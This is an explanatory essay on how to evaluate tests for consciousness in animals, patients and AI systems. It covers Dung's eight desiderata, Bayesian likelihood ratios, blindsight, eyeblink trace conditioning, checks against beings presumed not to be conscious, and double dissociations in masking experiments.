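# How to judge a set of tests for consciousness

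## What is a test of consciousness, and what makes it strong evidence?

A test of consciousness is a procedure whose result should change an observer's confidence that some being, or one of its mental states, is conscious. Researchers have proposed such tests for animals, infants, patients who stay unresponsive after a brain injury and, more recently, AI systems. The results bear on theories of what consciousness is, and also on ethics, since people can harm a being that can suffer. Because the many proposed tests have little in common, *Assessing tests of animal consciousness* (Dung, 2022) addresses what would make any such test convincing. It lists eight desiderata, which are features that make a pass stronger evidence of consciousness.

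In this debate, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, gives the usual explanation that a being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being. Tasting sugar, feeling pain and seeing a patch of red all count, but intelligence in itself does not. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), allow a test to look for attention or some other capacity, but only as a means of detecting experience, and only if there is reason to think that the two occur together.

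One can ask whether a being has the capacity for consciousness at all, or whether it is conscious right now. Bayne and colleagues write mainly about the second question, which is the one doctors need answered about an unresponsive patient. Dung asks whether a given species has the capacity. The two questions are connected, because an animal that consciously perceives a flash of light must have the capacity for consciousness.

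### Why report matters, and what goes missing without it

Researchers usually test for consciousness in healthy adult humans by asking them what they experience. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, call verbal report the gold standard for measuring felt emotion, although they note that some people recognise their own feelings badly, others lie, and memory distorts later reports. Researchers also use reports to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. For example, a volunteer can look at the same faint image a hundred times and say each time whether they saw it. The experimenter can then compare brain activity or hand movements between the times the volunteer saw the image and the times they didn't.

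An animal cannot do this, at least not in words. As a result, according to Paul and colleagues, nobody knows for certain which species have any conscious experience, and there is no agreed way to find out what the experience is like for those that do. Humans perceive and respond to a good deal without consciousness, so behaviour is not a straightforward substitute.

Subliminal stimuli, which fall below the threshold at which people report perceiving anything, are the standard laboratory case. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* describes a type of experiment in which a volunteer presses one key for a "1" and another for a "2". Just before each digit appears, the experimenter flashes another digit very briefly and hides it with a mask, an image shown close to it in time. Volunteers respond faster when the hidden digit calls for the same key as the visible one, and more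 slowly when it calls for the other key (*Mechanisms of subliminal response priming*). So a digit that people do not report seeing still affects how quickly they press the key. In some of these studies, though, a stimulus can seem invisible merely because the check on its visibility used too few data or an unreliable measure, as Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*.

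Blindsight is the best-known clinical case. After damage to the primary visual cortex, some patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when they guess what is there, they do much better than chance. *A little history goes a long way* recounts how Larry Weiskrantz, who introduced the term, had patients press another key after each forced guess to indicate whether they had seen the stimulus. One much-studied patient, GY, had damage that mainly affected his right visual field. Persaud and colleagues (2011) showed him weaker stimuli on his good side so that he could tell stimuli apart equally well on both sides. According to Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, he reported awareness 43% of the time on the good side and 3% on the blind side.

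Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, disputes that the 97% were unconscious. He argues that the patients have poor and odd visual experiences, which they are too cautious to report as seeing. Michel and Lau reply that both figures come from the same man in the same experiment, so general caution cannot explain the gap. GY also bet money on his guesses as readily on his blind side as on the other. Phillips can still say that GY applied a stricter standard for "seeing" to his blind side only, but it is then hard to explain why that standard didn't affect his betting. Whoever is right, the case is awkward for anyone who hopes to infer consciousness from performance, because an observer who had only GY's choices, and not his comments, would have found no difference between the two sides.

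Researchers who study animals are mostly in that observer's position, even if some have trained monkeys to give something close to a comment.

### Evidence as a change in confidence

Dung starts from the view that no evidence is definitive for beings that can't describe their experience in flexible, untrained language. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* similarly concludes that for every proposed indicator, someone could devise a mechanism that imitates the relevant function and can be described without mentioning consciousness, but that the indicators still have some value. A test result can therefore only make us more or less confident that a being is conscious. In Sebo's example, a scientist who is 75% confident that an organism is conscious finds that it integrates information from its senses more than expected, and becomes 80% confident.

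How much a test result should change anyone's beliefs depends on the test's *sensitivity* and *specificity*, which doctors also use to describe diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the probability that a conscious being passes, so a highly sensitive test produces few false negatives. Specificity is the probability that a non-conscious being fails, so a highly specific test produces few false positives.

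A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ, as an example from Bayne and colleagues shows. In the command-following test, a doctor asks an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis, or walking through their home, while a scanner or electrodes record brain activity. The patient passes if the activity resembles that of healthy people who follow the instruction. Among humans the specificity is presumably high, because it is hard to see how an unconscious patient could pass. The sensitivity is presumably lower, because a conscious patient may not hear or understand the instruction. For certain AI systems, Bayne and colleagues expect the reverse, high sensitivity and low specificity, since such a system might follow commands whether or not it is conscious. A test's specificity therefore depends on the population being tested, and a figure for humans may not hold for other populations.

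Sensitivity and specificity together determine the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a result is if the being is conscious than if it is not.

- Likelihood ratio of a pass = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- Likelihood ratio of a failure = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Confidence can be written as odds, so 30% confidence is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying the odds before the result by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio above 1 raises confidence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

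In a hypothetical example, an observer is 30% confident before a test that an animal is conscious. The animal would pass with probability 0.3 if it is conscious and 0.05 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the animal is conscious by 6, from 3:7 to 18:7, which raises the observer's confidence to 72%.

If the same numbers apply to 1,000 species, 300 are conscious, and 90 of those pass. Of the 700 that are not conscious, 35 also pass. So 90 of the 125 passes, or 72%, come from conscious species. Of the 875 species that fail, 210, or 24%, are conscious. A pass therefore raises the observer's estimate that a species is conscious from 30% to 72%, and a failure lowers it to 24%.

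Failing this test is only weak evidence against consciousness because most of the animals fail it, conscious or not. A conscious animal fails with probability 0.7 and a non-conscious one with probability 0.95, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is about 0.74. In real cases too, a conscious animal might fail a memory test because it has a poor memory or because the reward did not interest it.

Sebo reports the complaint that researchers who look for markers of consciousness lean towards confirming evidence, and he agrees that the presence of a marker may raise confidence more than its absence lowers it. In the invented example, at least, this asymmetry doesn't create a bias. Only one species in eight passes, so the rare large rises offset the common small falls, and the average over all 1,000 species is still 30%. The bias would come in if someone counted the passes but ignored the failures,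 each of which lowers confidence by six percentage points.

A second test could have the opposite asymmetry. If conscious animals pass it with probability 0.95 and non-conscious ones with probability 0.7, then from the same starting confidence of 30%, a pass raises confidence only to about 37%, while a failure lowers it to about 7%. This is a good *negative* test, meaning that a failure counts heavily against consciousness. The first test is a good *positive* test, meaning that a pass counts heavily in favour.

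Which kind people need depends on their purpose. At a slaughterhouse, workers have to identify any animal that is still conscious after stunning so that they can stun it again. *Stunning methods and slaughter of rabbits for human consumption* therefore treats the signs that inspectors look for as diagnostic tests, with "conscious" as the positive outcome. A sensitivity of 0.3 would be unacceptable there, because the check would miss seven in ten conscious rabbits. For someone who wants to know whether fish or bees have experiences at all, the same sensitivity is tolerable as long as false positives are rare.

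Dung restricts his list to positive tests because all of his desiderata concern either behaviour that resembles human behaviour or fairly advanced cognitive abilities. An animal could be conscious but lack the intelligence for such tests, or it could express its experience in ways no human would recognise. These tests will therefore tend to have low sensitivity, so failing them is only weak evidence against consciousness.

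The first of two complications in using this arithmetic is that the result depends on the starting probability. Two people who agree about a test can still disagree about how likely an animal is to be conscious, because they started from different probabilities. Sebo suggests 25, 50 or 75% as possible middle-ground figures for beings that seem relevantly similar to clear cases of consciousness, and a pass on the invented test would raise these to about 67, 86 and 95%.

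A more serious complication is that nobody can measure sensitivity and specificity directly outside the agreed cases. To count false positives, one must already know which beings are not conscious, and as Bayne and colleagues remark, anyone who knew that would not need the test. They treat the trustworthiness of the estimates as a separate property, which they call rational confidence. A false-positive rate of 0.05 that rests on good experiments deserves more trust than the same figure with no evidence behind it. An error in the figure can also matter a great deal. If the true rate in the invented example had been 0.2, a pass would have raised confidence only to 39%.

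### The eight desiderata

Researchers have proposed a wide variety of tests for consciousness in animals. Some look to learning, for example whether an animal can connect two events separated in time. In research on pain, common tests include whether an injured animal seeks out painkillers and whether it will put up with a shock to get food. The philosopher Michael Tye has counted susceptibility to perceptual illusions as evidence, along with the ability to infer that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. Others prefer metacognition, which an experimenter might test by letting an animal decline a question when it is unsure of the answer. Some researchers also propose tool use and the recognition of kin.

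Nobody can look up the sensitivity and specificity of such tests, so we need indirect grounds for thinking that a pass would be unlikely without consciousness. Dung's desiderata supply these grounds and fall into three groups, based on analogy with human behaviour, theories of consciousness, and the experimental methods scientists use to study consciousness in humans.

| Group | Desideratum | In plain words |
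|---|---|---|
| Analogy with human behaviour | 1a. Human-like, non-reflexive response | The animal does roughly what a human would do in the same situation, and does it more flexibly than a simple reflex allows. |
| | 1b. Dependence on consciousness in humans | Experiments indicate that humans cannot do the same thing, or cannot do it as well, without consciousness. |
| | 1c. Double dissociation | Consciously perceived stimuli change human performance in one direction and unconsciously perceived stimuli change it in the other, and the animal shows the same pattern. |
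| Theories of consciousness | 2a. Selective attention | The animal picks out some signals for deeper processing and suppresses others. |
| | 2b. Information integration | The animal brings together contents from several cognitive systems and makes the result available to them. |
| | 2c. Metacognition | The animal represents or monitors its own mental states, such as its uncertainty. |
| Methods of human consciousness science | 3a. Controlled manipulation of awareness | The experimenter changes whether the animal consciously perceives a stimulus, and keeps the stimulus as constant as possible. |
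| | 3b. Correlation between tests | Passes on different tests occur together, across species or across stimulus conditions. |

Dung's central claim is that, other things being equal, a pass is stronger evidence the more of these a test satisfies. He does not calculate likelihood ratios, but his claim can be expressed with them. Suppose we know only that some behaviour is not a reflex (1a). Unconscious processes can produce plenty of flexible behaviour in humans, so a cautious observer might put the chance of a false positive at 0.2. Then someone shows experimentally that humans cannot produce the behaviour unless they are conscious of the stimulus (1b). If that finding lowers the observer's estimate to 0.05, a pass now raises the probability that the animal is conscious from 30% to 72%, where before it would have raised it only to 39%. The same behaviour is stronger evidence because there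 is now better reason to think that a non-conscious animal would have failed.

Scoring tests out of eight would be a mistake, though, because Dung attaches no weights to the desiderata and plainly does not regard them as equal. He describes 1a as a first step, and considers behaviour that matches a human double dissociation the best evidence so far that any animal is conscious. The two desiderata in the last group only strengthen a test that already has something else in its favour. Some desiderata also have drawbacks. A test that demands metacognition may be harder to pass by accident, but many conscious animals may also be unable to pass it, which would make the test more specific but less sensitive.

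Dung applies the same list to a battery, meaning a set of tests on the same being or species that researchers judge together. No single test in a battery has to satisfy the whole list, because one test can supply what another lacks. How far researchers can multiply the likelihood ratios of several tests together depends on whether the tests share sources of error.

### The theories behind the second group

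The second group relies on theories of consciousness. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 that researchers take seriously, and five of these come up repeatedly in discussions of animals.

According to *global workspace theory*, the brain contains many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. In *higher-order theories*, a mental state such as a perception is conscious only if the being also represents that state in an appropriate way. Supporters disagree about how sophisticated the representation has to be, and so about whether most animals are capable of it. Defenders of *recurrent processing theory* think consciousness depends on signals looping back within the brain's sensory pathways, rather than only passing forward through them, and doesn't require a brain-wide broadcast.

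*Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a quantity, Φ (phi), which measures the information a system would lose if it were divided into parts. On this theory, consciousness comes in degrees, and any physical system with enough Φ is conscious, whatever it is made of. *Midbrain theories* place the basis of consciousness in the upper brainstem, an evolutionarily old region that brings together perception, motivation and the choice of action. Paul and colleagues trace the recent form of these theories to Bjorn Merker. They are a minority view in research on humans, but if they are right, consciousness is probably very widespread among animals.

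Dung looks for capacities that several of the theories connect with consciousness, so that evidence of such a capacity keeps some of its value whichever theory turns out to be true. How much value it has still depends on the theory one holds. For example, evidence of metacognition will impress a higher-order theorist far more than a defender of recurrent processing. Someone who thinks that bare feeling needs only a brainstem will consider all three capacities more sophisticated than consciousness requires. They can accept the second group as a source of positive tests, but will conclude nothing from an animal's failure on those tests.

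## When does behaviour like ours suggest consciousness?

The first group of desiderata rests on an argument from analogy. People limp after treading on a nail because the foot hurts, so a dog that limps after doing the same is probably in pain too. Dung takes the general form of this argument from Michael Tye's principle, named after Newton, that like effects suggest like causes. If a conscious experience causes some behaviour in humans, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have evidence that defeats the inference.

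The reason to accept the principle is that it gives a simpler explanation. Pain already explains the human's limp, so anyone who explains the dog's limp by some unfelt process adds a second kind of cause and needs a reason to think dogs work differently.

### What would defeat the inference?

Key (2014) argues in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* that mammals and birds have the neural architecture that consciousness requires and that fish lack it. If he is right, a fish that reacts to an injury feels no pain, however much its behaviour resembles ours.

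Tye's principle needs an exception for such defeaters, or it would make us far too ready to attribute consciousness. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points out that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a shock even when disconnected from the brain, and that a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn this too. Few people would conclude from this alone that the cord is in pain. But Birch doubts that anyone can say what counts as a defeater without a theory of consciousness. Tye, for example, denies that lacking a cortex is a defeater, citing children born with severe damage to the cortex who, according to their carers, turn towards objects and seem to recognise their siblings. Critics reply that these children have varying amounts of cortex left. Birch also argues that clear evidence of consciousness without a cortex would already give us the basis for a midbrain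 theory like Merker's, so we would hardly need a principle that was meant to do without theories. Dung attributes a similar objection to Michel, that we would need to know a good deal about which beings are conscious before we could specify the defeaters.

Dung replies that this asks too much. An inference to the best explanation can be good even though later evidence might overturn it. A doctor who sees a typical measles rash can reasonably suspect measles before ruling out every other cause.

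That seems right, but it doesn't establish how strong the inference is. The doctor knows roughly how often other illnesses produce the same rash, but nobody knows how often non-conscious animals produce the same behaviour as conscious ones. Someone who finds Key's argument plausible will expect this to happen often, and Tye's principle by itself gives them little reason to reconsider. Experiments on humans might, because they can show whether people ever manage the behaviour without consciousness, and researchers can run them without first deciding which animals are conscious. So Birch's objection is serious if we rely on resemblance alone, but less so if we also have the evidence that desideratum 1b requires.

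Evolutionary distance also matters. Humans and monkeys inherited much of their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so similar behaviour in the two probably has similar causes. A bee has about a million neurons, arranged so differently that, as Birch notes, it lacks even the basic division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. Natural selection may have produced similar behaviour in bees and humans through different mechanisms. Dung therefore thinks that the strength of an analogy depends both on how alike two species are overall and on how closely the particular behaviour matches. A rough match may be enough to suggest consciousness in a monkey, but a bee's behaviour would need to match ours more closely.

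### Reflexes and flexible behaviour

Desideratum 1a excludes simple reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove. The neurons responsible are mostly in the spinal cord and brainstem, and the hand moves whether or not the person feels pain. Dung supports this with evidence from patients. Some people in a vegetative state cry out, grimace or pull away from a harmful stimulus. People with a complete spinal cord injury feel nothing in their legs, yet their legs still draw back. The spinal patients are better evidence because they can say that they feel nothing, whereas patients in a vegetative state can't report what they feel and might be conscious.

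Behaviour counts as less reflexive the more flexible it is and the more it draws on memory, planning or a representation of the surroundings. For instance, an animal that keeps its weight off an injured leg for days is doing more than pulling the leg away by reflex. Most research on animal pain looks for such responses.

Flexible behaviour can also be unconscious. People have driven cars while sleepwalking. The visual pathway that guides our hands can also steer a precise grasp unconsciously. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the evidence on fish pain, Mason and Lavery (2022) describe patients with blindsight who reach for an object they say they cannot see, and who open finger and thumb to the right width for it. They can no longer do this if they have to wait two seconds after the object is presented before reaching.

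The sleepwalking driver is a weaker counterexample than it appears, because the driver learned to drive while awake. Consciousness might be needed to learn a skill but not to use it afterwards. Mason and Lavery raise the same doubt about experiments in which subliminal pictures of money make people squeeze a handle harder. The experimenters had told the volunteers what to do, and it is unclear whether the volunteers could have learned the task from subliminal rewards alone. A test that requires an animal to learn something new may therefore be more informative than one that relies on a skill it already has.

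Intuition is a poor guide to which behaviours need consciousness, which is why Dung's desideratum 1b calls for experiments on humans.

### Trace conditioning

The best-studied candidate is trace conditioning, a form of classical conditioning. In classical conditioning, a person or animal learns that one event signals another. For example, a tone might signal a puff of air to the eye. At first only the puff causes a blink. After many pairings, the tone also causes a blink, just before the puff arrives.

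In *delay conditioning* the signal is still present when the puff comes. In *trace conditioning* the signal has already stopped, and there is a gap before the puff. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (2013) used these timings:

| | Signal | Gap | Puff of air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay conditioning | 1,350 milliseconds | None | The last 100 milliseconds of the signal |
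| Trace conditioning | 250 milliseconds | 1,000 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds, after the gap |

In both versions, the puff starts 1,250 milliseconds after the signal starts, so the person has the same time to prepare a blink. Only trace conditioning requires the brain to retain something about the signal after it ends.

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire published the experiment that drew attention to this difference. Their volunteers heard two sounds, a tone and white noise, and a puff followed only one of them. Volunteers counted as having learned if they blinked more often to that sound than to the other. Afterwards a true-or-false questionnaire showed who had understood which sound came before the puff. For trace conditioning, Clark's slides, *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, list seven aware volunteers, seven unaware volunteers and four patients with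 amnesia. Over six blocks of 20 trials, only the aware volunteers learned. In delay conditioning all three groups learned, although none of the patients could say how the sounds and the puff were related.

These groups are very small. The slides list three unaware volunteers for delay conditioning in one place and seven in another.

People who notice a pattern may also differ in other ways from people who don't, so Clark and Squire next tried to control who noticed it. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), they gave some volunteers a demanding second task during conditioning. According to Birch, distracted people who showed no awareness of the relation between the stimuli could still learn in delay conditioning but not in trace conditioning. Each condition had nine distracted volunteers.

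A later experiment from the same group used the gambler's fallacy. People tend to expect a puff after several tones without one, and to expect none after several tones with one. In trace conditioning, volunteers blinked more when they expected a puff. In delay conditioning, they blinked more after a run of puffs, when they least expected another. The learned blink seemed to follow conscious expectation only in trace conditioning.

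Dung cites Clark and Squire's work to support the claim that people must consciously perceive the stimuli for trace conditioning to occur. The experiments show something slightly different, because the sounds and the puff weren't hidden and the unaware volunteers just didn't know how the two were related. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* quotes Clark and Squire as concluding that trace conditioning requires "conscious knowledge". A person can hear every tone and still not notice what it predicts. To find out whether conscious perception of the tone matters, researchers have to compare tones that people hear with tones that they don't, which masking makes possible.

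### What later experiments found

Other laboratories have supported Clark and Squire's findings on trace conditioning more than their findings on delay conditioning. Knuttinen et al. (2001) tested younger and older adults with both procedures and found that awareness was associated with learning in each. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011) describes two experiments using Clark and Squire's procedure, in which only aware participants learned in either version. The 2013 experiment with the timings above had 166 participants and also found a strong relationship between awareness and conditioning, with or without a gap.

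A correlation leaves open whether awareness helps people learn or merely accompanies learning. Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, addressed this for delay conditioning. Eighty students watched coloured shapes and pressed a button whenever one repeated. They also had to respond to a tone but hold back when they felt a puff of air. These tasks kept their attention on the shapes and the puffs. For three of the four groups, one particular shape always came before the puff, and only the instructions differed:

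- The experimenters told 20 students which shape predicted the puff. All 20 were aware of the relation afterwards, and they learned to blink from the first block of trials.
- They told another 20 only that the two tasks were related. Sixteen worked out how, and this group's blinks gradually came to distinguish the shapes.
- They told a third group of 20 nothing. Nine worked it out, and the group as a whole did no better than a fourth group, for whom the shapes predicted nothing.

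This is better evidence that awareness contributes to learning, because the experimenters changed awareness and the blinks changed with it.

But in *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning*, Bolaram, Coe and colleagues (2020) found delay conditioning without awareness. Their 60 students watched a silent film during the sounds and puffs. When the sounds were a tone and white noise, which are easy to tell apart, unaware students learned as well as aware ones. With two fairly similar tones, unaware students learned later than aware ones. With two very similar tones, nobody learned, even though three quarters of the group were aware of which tone predicted the puff, so awareness did not guarantee learning either. The experimenters caution that the subgroups were small, and that laboratories differ in how they measure awareness and in which blinks they count.

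It is hard to know which blinks to count, because a person who knows that a puff is coming can decide to blink. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* excluded blinks that looked deliberate, but acknowledges that other researchers have questioned the method. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) treats the role of deliberate blinking as unresolved. If aware participants blinked on purpose, their results would reflect a human strategy, and we could infer little from them about learning in rabbits or flies. *Fast implicit and slow explicit learning of temporal context* (2025) reported that people's anticipatory blinks were almost always more consistent in their timing than their button presses, and that in most participants the timing of the two was unrelated. This suggests that anticipatory blinks are not just another deliberate response, though it doesn't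 settle whether they require awareness.

A 2022 result counts against some critics' view that all associative learning in humans requires awareness of what predicts what. In *Conditioned up and down modulations of short latency gamma band oscillations*, none of the volunteers noticed which image predicted the unpleasant event, but they responded about 32 milliseconds faster to a dot after that image than after the others.

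Birch points out that trace conditioning would still be linked to consciousness even if delay conditioning were too. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) accordingly treats trace conditioning in an animal as some, but not conclusive, evidence of conscious perception. The human experiments support a claim of about that strength for the eyeblink version with a gap of around a second.

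### Does consciousness have to be necessary?

Dung holds that Tye's principle applies only if consciousness is always among the causes of the behaviour in humans. If humans sometimes produce the behaviour unconsciously, the argument from economy fails, because we already know of both a conscious and an unconscious mechanism for it. Supposing that an animal uses the conscious one is then no more economical than supposing that it uses the other.

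This is right about economy, though such behaviour may still be weak evidence. If humans can do something unconsciously, but only rarely and after long practice, that shows that a non-conscious animal could do it, but it doesn't show that many of them would. When researchers discover an unconscious way to produce the behaviour, the likelihood ratio falls, and it falls further the more easily the behaviour can be produced that way.

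Birch's requirement is weaker. He asks only that consciousness *facilitate* an ability, meaning that people use it faster or more reliably when they consciously perceive the stimulus, all else being equal. His example is learning to adapt when a rule is reversed. Experimenters showed volunteers arrowheads, then asked them to indicate on which side of the screen a target appeared. The arrowheads influenced responses whether or not they were masked to prevent conscious perception. But only volunteers who consciously saw the arrowheads learned what they currently predicted, and adapted within 100 trials when the experimenters reversed the rule. Birch notes that the experiment doesn't rule out unconscious learning over thousands of trials.

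Mason and Lavery describe cats that, after experimenters had removed their cerebral hemispheres, learned which of two tones predicted a shock. The cats learned slowly, but they also learned the reversal when the experimenters swapped the tones. Reversal learning alone is therefore poor evidence of consciousness, though rapid reversal learning might be better. Dung accepts this way of reconciling Birch's requirement with his own. If people need consciousness to perform at a certain speed or accuracy, an animal must match that speed or accuracy for its behaviour to suggest consciousness.

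It is hard to say what speed would count as evidence of consciousness in another species. A bee might be slower than a human because its memory is worse, or faster because the task suits it. A threshold taken from human volunteers therefore means little for other species, and researchers would do better to compare the same animal's performance with and without conscious perception.

### Checking tests against beings presumed not to be conscious

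Another way to examine a test is to give it to beings that almost everyone takes to lack consciousness. If they pass, the test probably produces false positives. Dung credits Elizabeth Irvine with pioneering the method. She used the nematode *C. elegans*, which can make simple trade-offs between benefits and harms. Mason and Lavery extend it to four kinds of case, each of which depends on an assumption:

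| Presumed non-conscious case | Assumption | Example of what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cords disconnected from the brain | Animals with brains need them for consciousness. | Learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks |
| Plants and protozoa | Consciousness requires a nervous system. | *Paramecium*, which has a single cell, learns to jerk away from a vibration that signals a shock. |
| Decerebrate mammals and birds, which have lost the cerebrum | Mammals and birds need a cerebrum for consciousness. | Decerebrate rats cry out, lick a wound and attack. |
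| Humans unaware of a stimulus | People who report no awareness of it had none. | Sleepers learn that a cue signals a shock. |

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. Decerebrate animals keep most of the brainstem, sometimes including the upper part that Merker considers essential to consciousness, so someone who accepts his theory could doubt that they feel nothing. Humans assumed to be unaware may have had a faint experience, or one they forgot. They also belong to a conscious species, and Mason and Lavery concede that what an unconscious human can do may not show what a species without any capacity for consciousness could do.

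Mason and Lavery propose screening any indicator by asking whether it appears in cases presumed to be non-conscious, and whether in humans it always accompanies reported feelings. Trace conditioning in the broad sense fails the first test. Decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping humans have learned to link stimuli separated by a gap in time, and some experiments report the same with subliminal cues. Mason and Lavery therefore reject it as a marker, although they allow that learning how long the gap lasts may still require awareness.

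These findings are consistent with Clark and Squire's if "trace conditioning" covers more than one ability. Knuttinen et al. note that rabbits need the hippocampus, which is important for memory, to learn the eyeblink response across a gap of 500 milliseconds. Decerebration removes the hippocampus, so the guinea pigs must have learned by some other means, perhaps because their task was easier. A researcher who tests bees for trace conditioning should therefore specify the length of the gap and check whether the bees have learned it.

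Delay conditioning raises a harder problem for desideratum 1b. Decerebrate rabbits can associate a signal with a shock. If Weidemann and her colleagues are right that awareness drives delay conditioning in healthy people, then awake humans might use conscious knowledge for something that a much simpler nervous system does without it. So even if humans never perform a task unconsciously, that would not show that other animals need consciousness for it. Both the human experiments and the check against presumed non-conscious cases are therefore necessary.

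### What the spinal rat shows

Learned avoidance may not be enough to show that an animal feels pain, even though it goes beyond a fixed reflex and humans often avoid things because they hurt. A rat's spinal cord can learn it without the brain. After experimenters cut the cord, the part below the cut can learn to hold a hind leg up for particular periods to avoid shocks to the foot. Once it has learned this with one leg, it learns faster with the other.

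Mason and Lavery conclude that such learning doesn't require consciousness, but they limit the conclusion to responses that the animal already had and merely adjusted. They know of no evidence that a spinal cord can learn an arbitrary new action. Decerebrate rats failed to learn to escape a tank of water by climbing onto a platform, while rats that had lost only the cortex succeeded. Learned avoidance is therefore too broad a category to use as a test. Learning an unfamiliar escape route may be better evidence of consciousness than learning to raise a leg for longer, which is very weak evidence.

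Someone could instead conclude that the spinal cord is conscious. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely they already thought it was that the cord is conscious and that the test works. Suppose an observer gives a 1% chance that the cord is conscious and a 50% chance that the test is worthless. Suppose also that a conscious being passes half the time whether or not the test is good, while a non-conscious being passes 5% of the time if the test is good and half the time if it is worthless. When the cord passes, the observer's confidence that it is conscious rises from 1% to just under 2%, and their confidence that the test is worthless rises from 50% to 90%. An observer who follows Merker might give a 50% chance that a decerebrate rat is conscious. With the same assumptions about the test, if the rat passes, that observer should be about 65% confident that it is conscious and equally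 confident that the test is worthless.

The presumption can therefore change with the evidence, as Dung says it should. He would begin to doubt it if one kind of being presumed non-conscious passed many tests that the other kinds failed. If decerebrate birds, for example, could do many things that plants, severed spinal cords and unaware humans could not, it would be more sensible to reconsider whether the birds are conscious than to discard all the tests. A test that all four kinds pass is much harder to defend, because its defender would have to answer four counterexamples.

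## What does a double dissociation show?

If people do better when they consciously perceive a stimulus, as desideratum 1b requires, the reason may simply be that a stimulus too faint to reach consciousness is also too faint to help with the task. Desideratum 1c therefore also requires the unconscious stimulus to affect performance in the opposite direction, for example by making people do worse than they would with no useful stimulus at all. An animal meets the desideratum if it shows the same reversal. The main example is a series of experiments on rhesus monkeys, but the reasoning comes from research on people, where "double dissociation" has a stricter meaning.

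### When two measures disagree

Experiments on unconscious perception usually compare two measurements. The *direct measure* is supposed to detect awareness, for example by counting how often a volunteer can name the direction of a masked arrow. The *indirect measure* detects only whether the brain processed the arrow, for example by testing whether the arrow speeds up or slows down a later key press.

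Schmidt (2008) argues in *Measuring unconscious cognition* that the two measures must concern the same feature of the stimulus. In one well-known experiment, volunteers judged whether a digit was above or below five, and a hidden digit shown just before it affected their speed. To check that the hidden digit was invisible, the experimenters asked volunteers to detect it or to tell it from random letters. Neither task tested whether volunteers could tell if the hidden digit was above or below five, which was the relevant question.

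Schmidt and his colleague Dirk Vorberg distinguish three ways in which the measures can come apart:

- In a *simple dissociation*, the direct measure is at chance, but the indirect measure still shows an effect.
- In a *sensitivity dissociation*, researchers put both measures on a common scale and find that the indirect effect is larger.
- In a *strict double dissociation*, some change to the experiment moves the two measures in opposite directions.

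A simple dissociation looks the most convincing because the volunteers seem to have no awareness at all, but it shows unconscious processing only if the direct measure registers every trace of awareness. In an experiment by Vorberg, Schmidt and others, people did no better than chance at naming the direction of a hidden arrow, over more than 3,000 trials each, yet the arrow still affected how quickly they responded to a later one. Schmidt compares the problem to an old barometer whose needle sometimes sticks until someone knocks on the case. If the direct measure sticks at zero while a little awareness remains, that awareness could explain the indirect effect.

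In a sensitivity dissociation, the direct measure can be above zero, but it must respond to conscious information at least as strongly as the indirect measure does, which is also hard to check.

A strict double dissociation needs weaker assumptions. Suppose an experimenter varies the delay between an arrow and its mask, and gets these invented results:

| | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
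| Direct measure: arrows named correctly | 80% | 60% |
| Indirect measure: effect of the arrow on response time | 20 milliseconds | 60 milliseconds |

Suppose that both measures depend only on conscious perception of the arrow, and that more of it never lowers either one. Volunteers named fewer arrows at the long delay, so they must have had less conscious information. But the arrow also affected their responses more at the long delay, so they must have had more. Both cannot be true, so at least one measure must also depend on some other source of information.

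This argument requires the tasks to match, and otherwise assumes only that more conscious information never lowers either measure. Neither measure has to be perfect, and nobody has to be completely unaware of the arrow. The volunteers must see it at least some of the time, or the direct measure could not change. Vorberg's team found the pattern with one of the four combinations of arrow and mask durations they tried. As the delay between arrow and mask grew, volunteers at first became worse at naming the arrow's direction, while the arrow's effect on their responses kept growing.

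According to Schmidt, such results show only that one source of information is not enough to explain the data. The two sources could both be conscious or both be unconscious, and we need other evidence to find out which.

### A reversal in a single measure

Researchers who study animals rarely have a direct measure, so they look for tasks in which conscious and unconscious perception have opposite effects on performance. Crump and Birch's *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* explains the idea with a word game. Volunteers are shown a word such as "SPICE", then asked to complete "SPI…" with any other word. If they saw "SPICE" clearly, they tend to give a different word, such as "SPIKE". If it was subliminal, they tend to answer "SPICE", because the exposure made the word easier to think of but they don't know that it is the one to avoid.

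Philip Merikle and Steve Joordens found a similar reversal with colours. Volunteers named the colour of a row of symbols that followed the word "RED" or "GREEN". People are normally faster when the word and colour match. In this experiment they usually didn't match, so a volunteer who noticed could learn to expect the other colour. Volunteers became faster on the mismatched trials when the masking was weak, but remained faster on the matched ones when it was strong.

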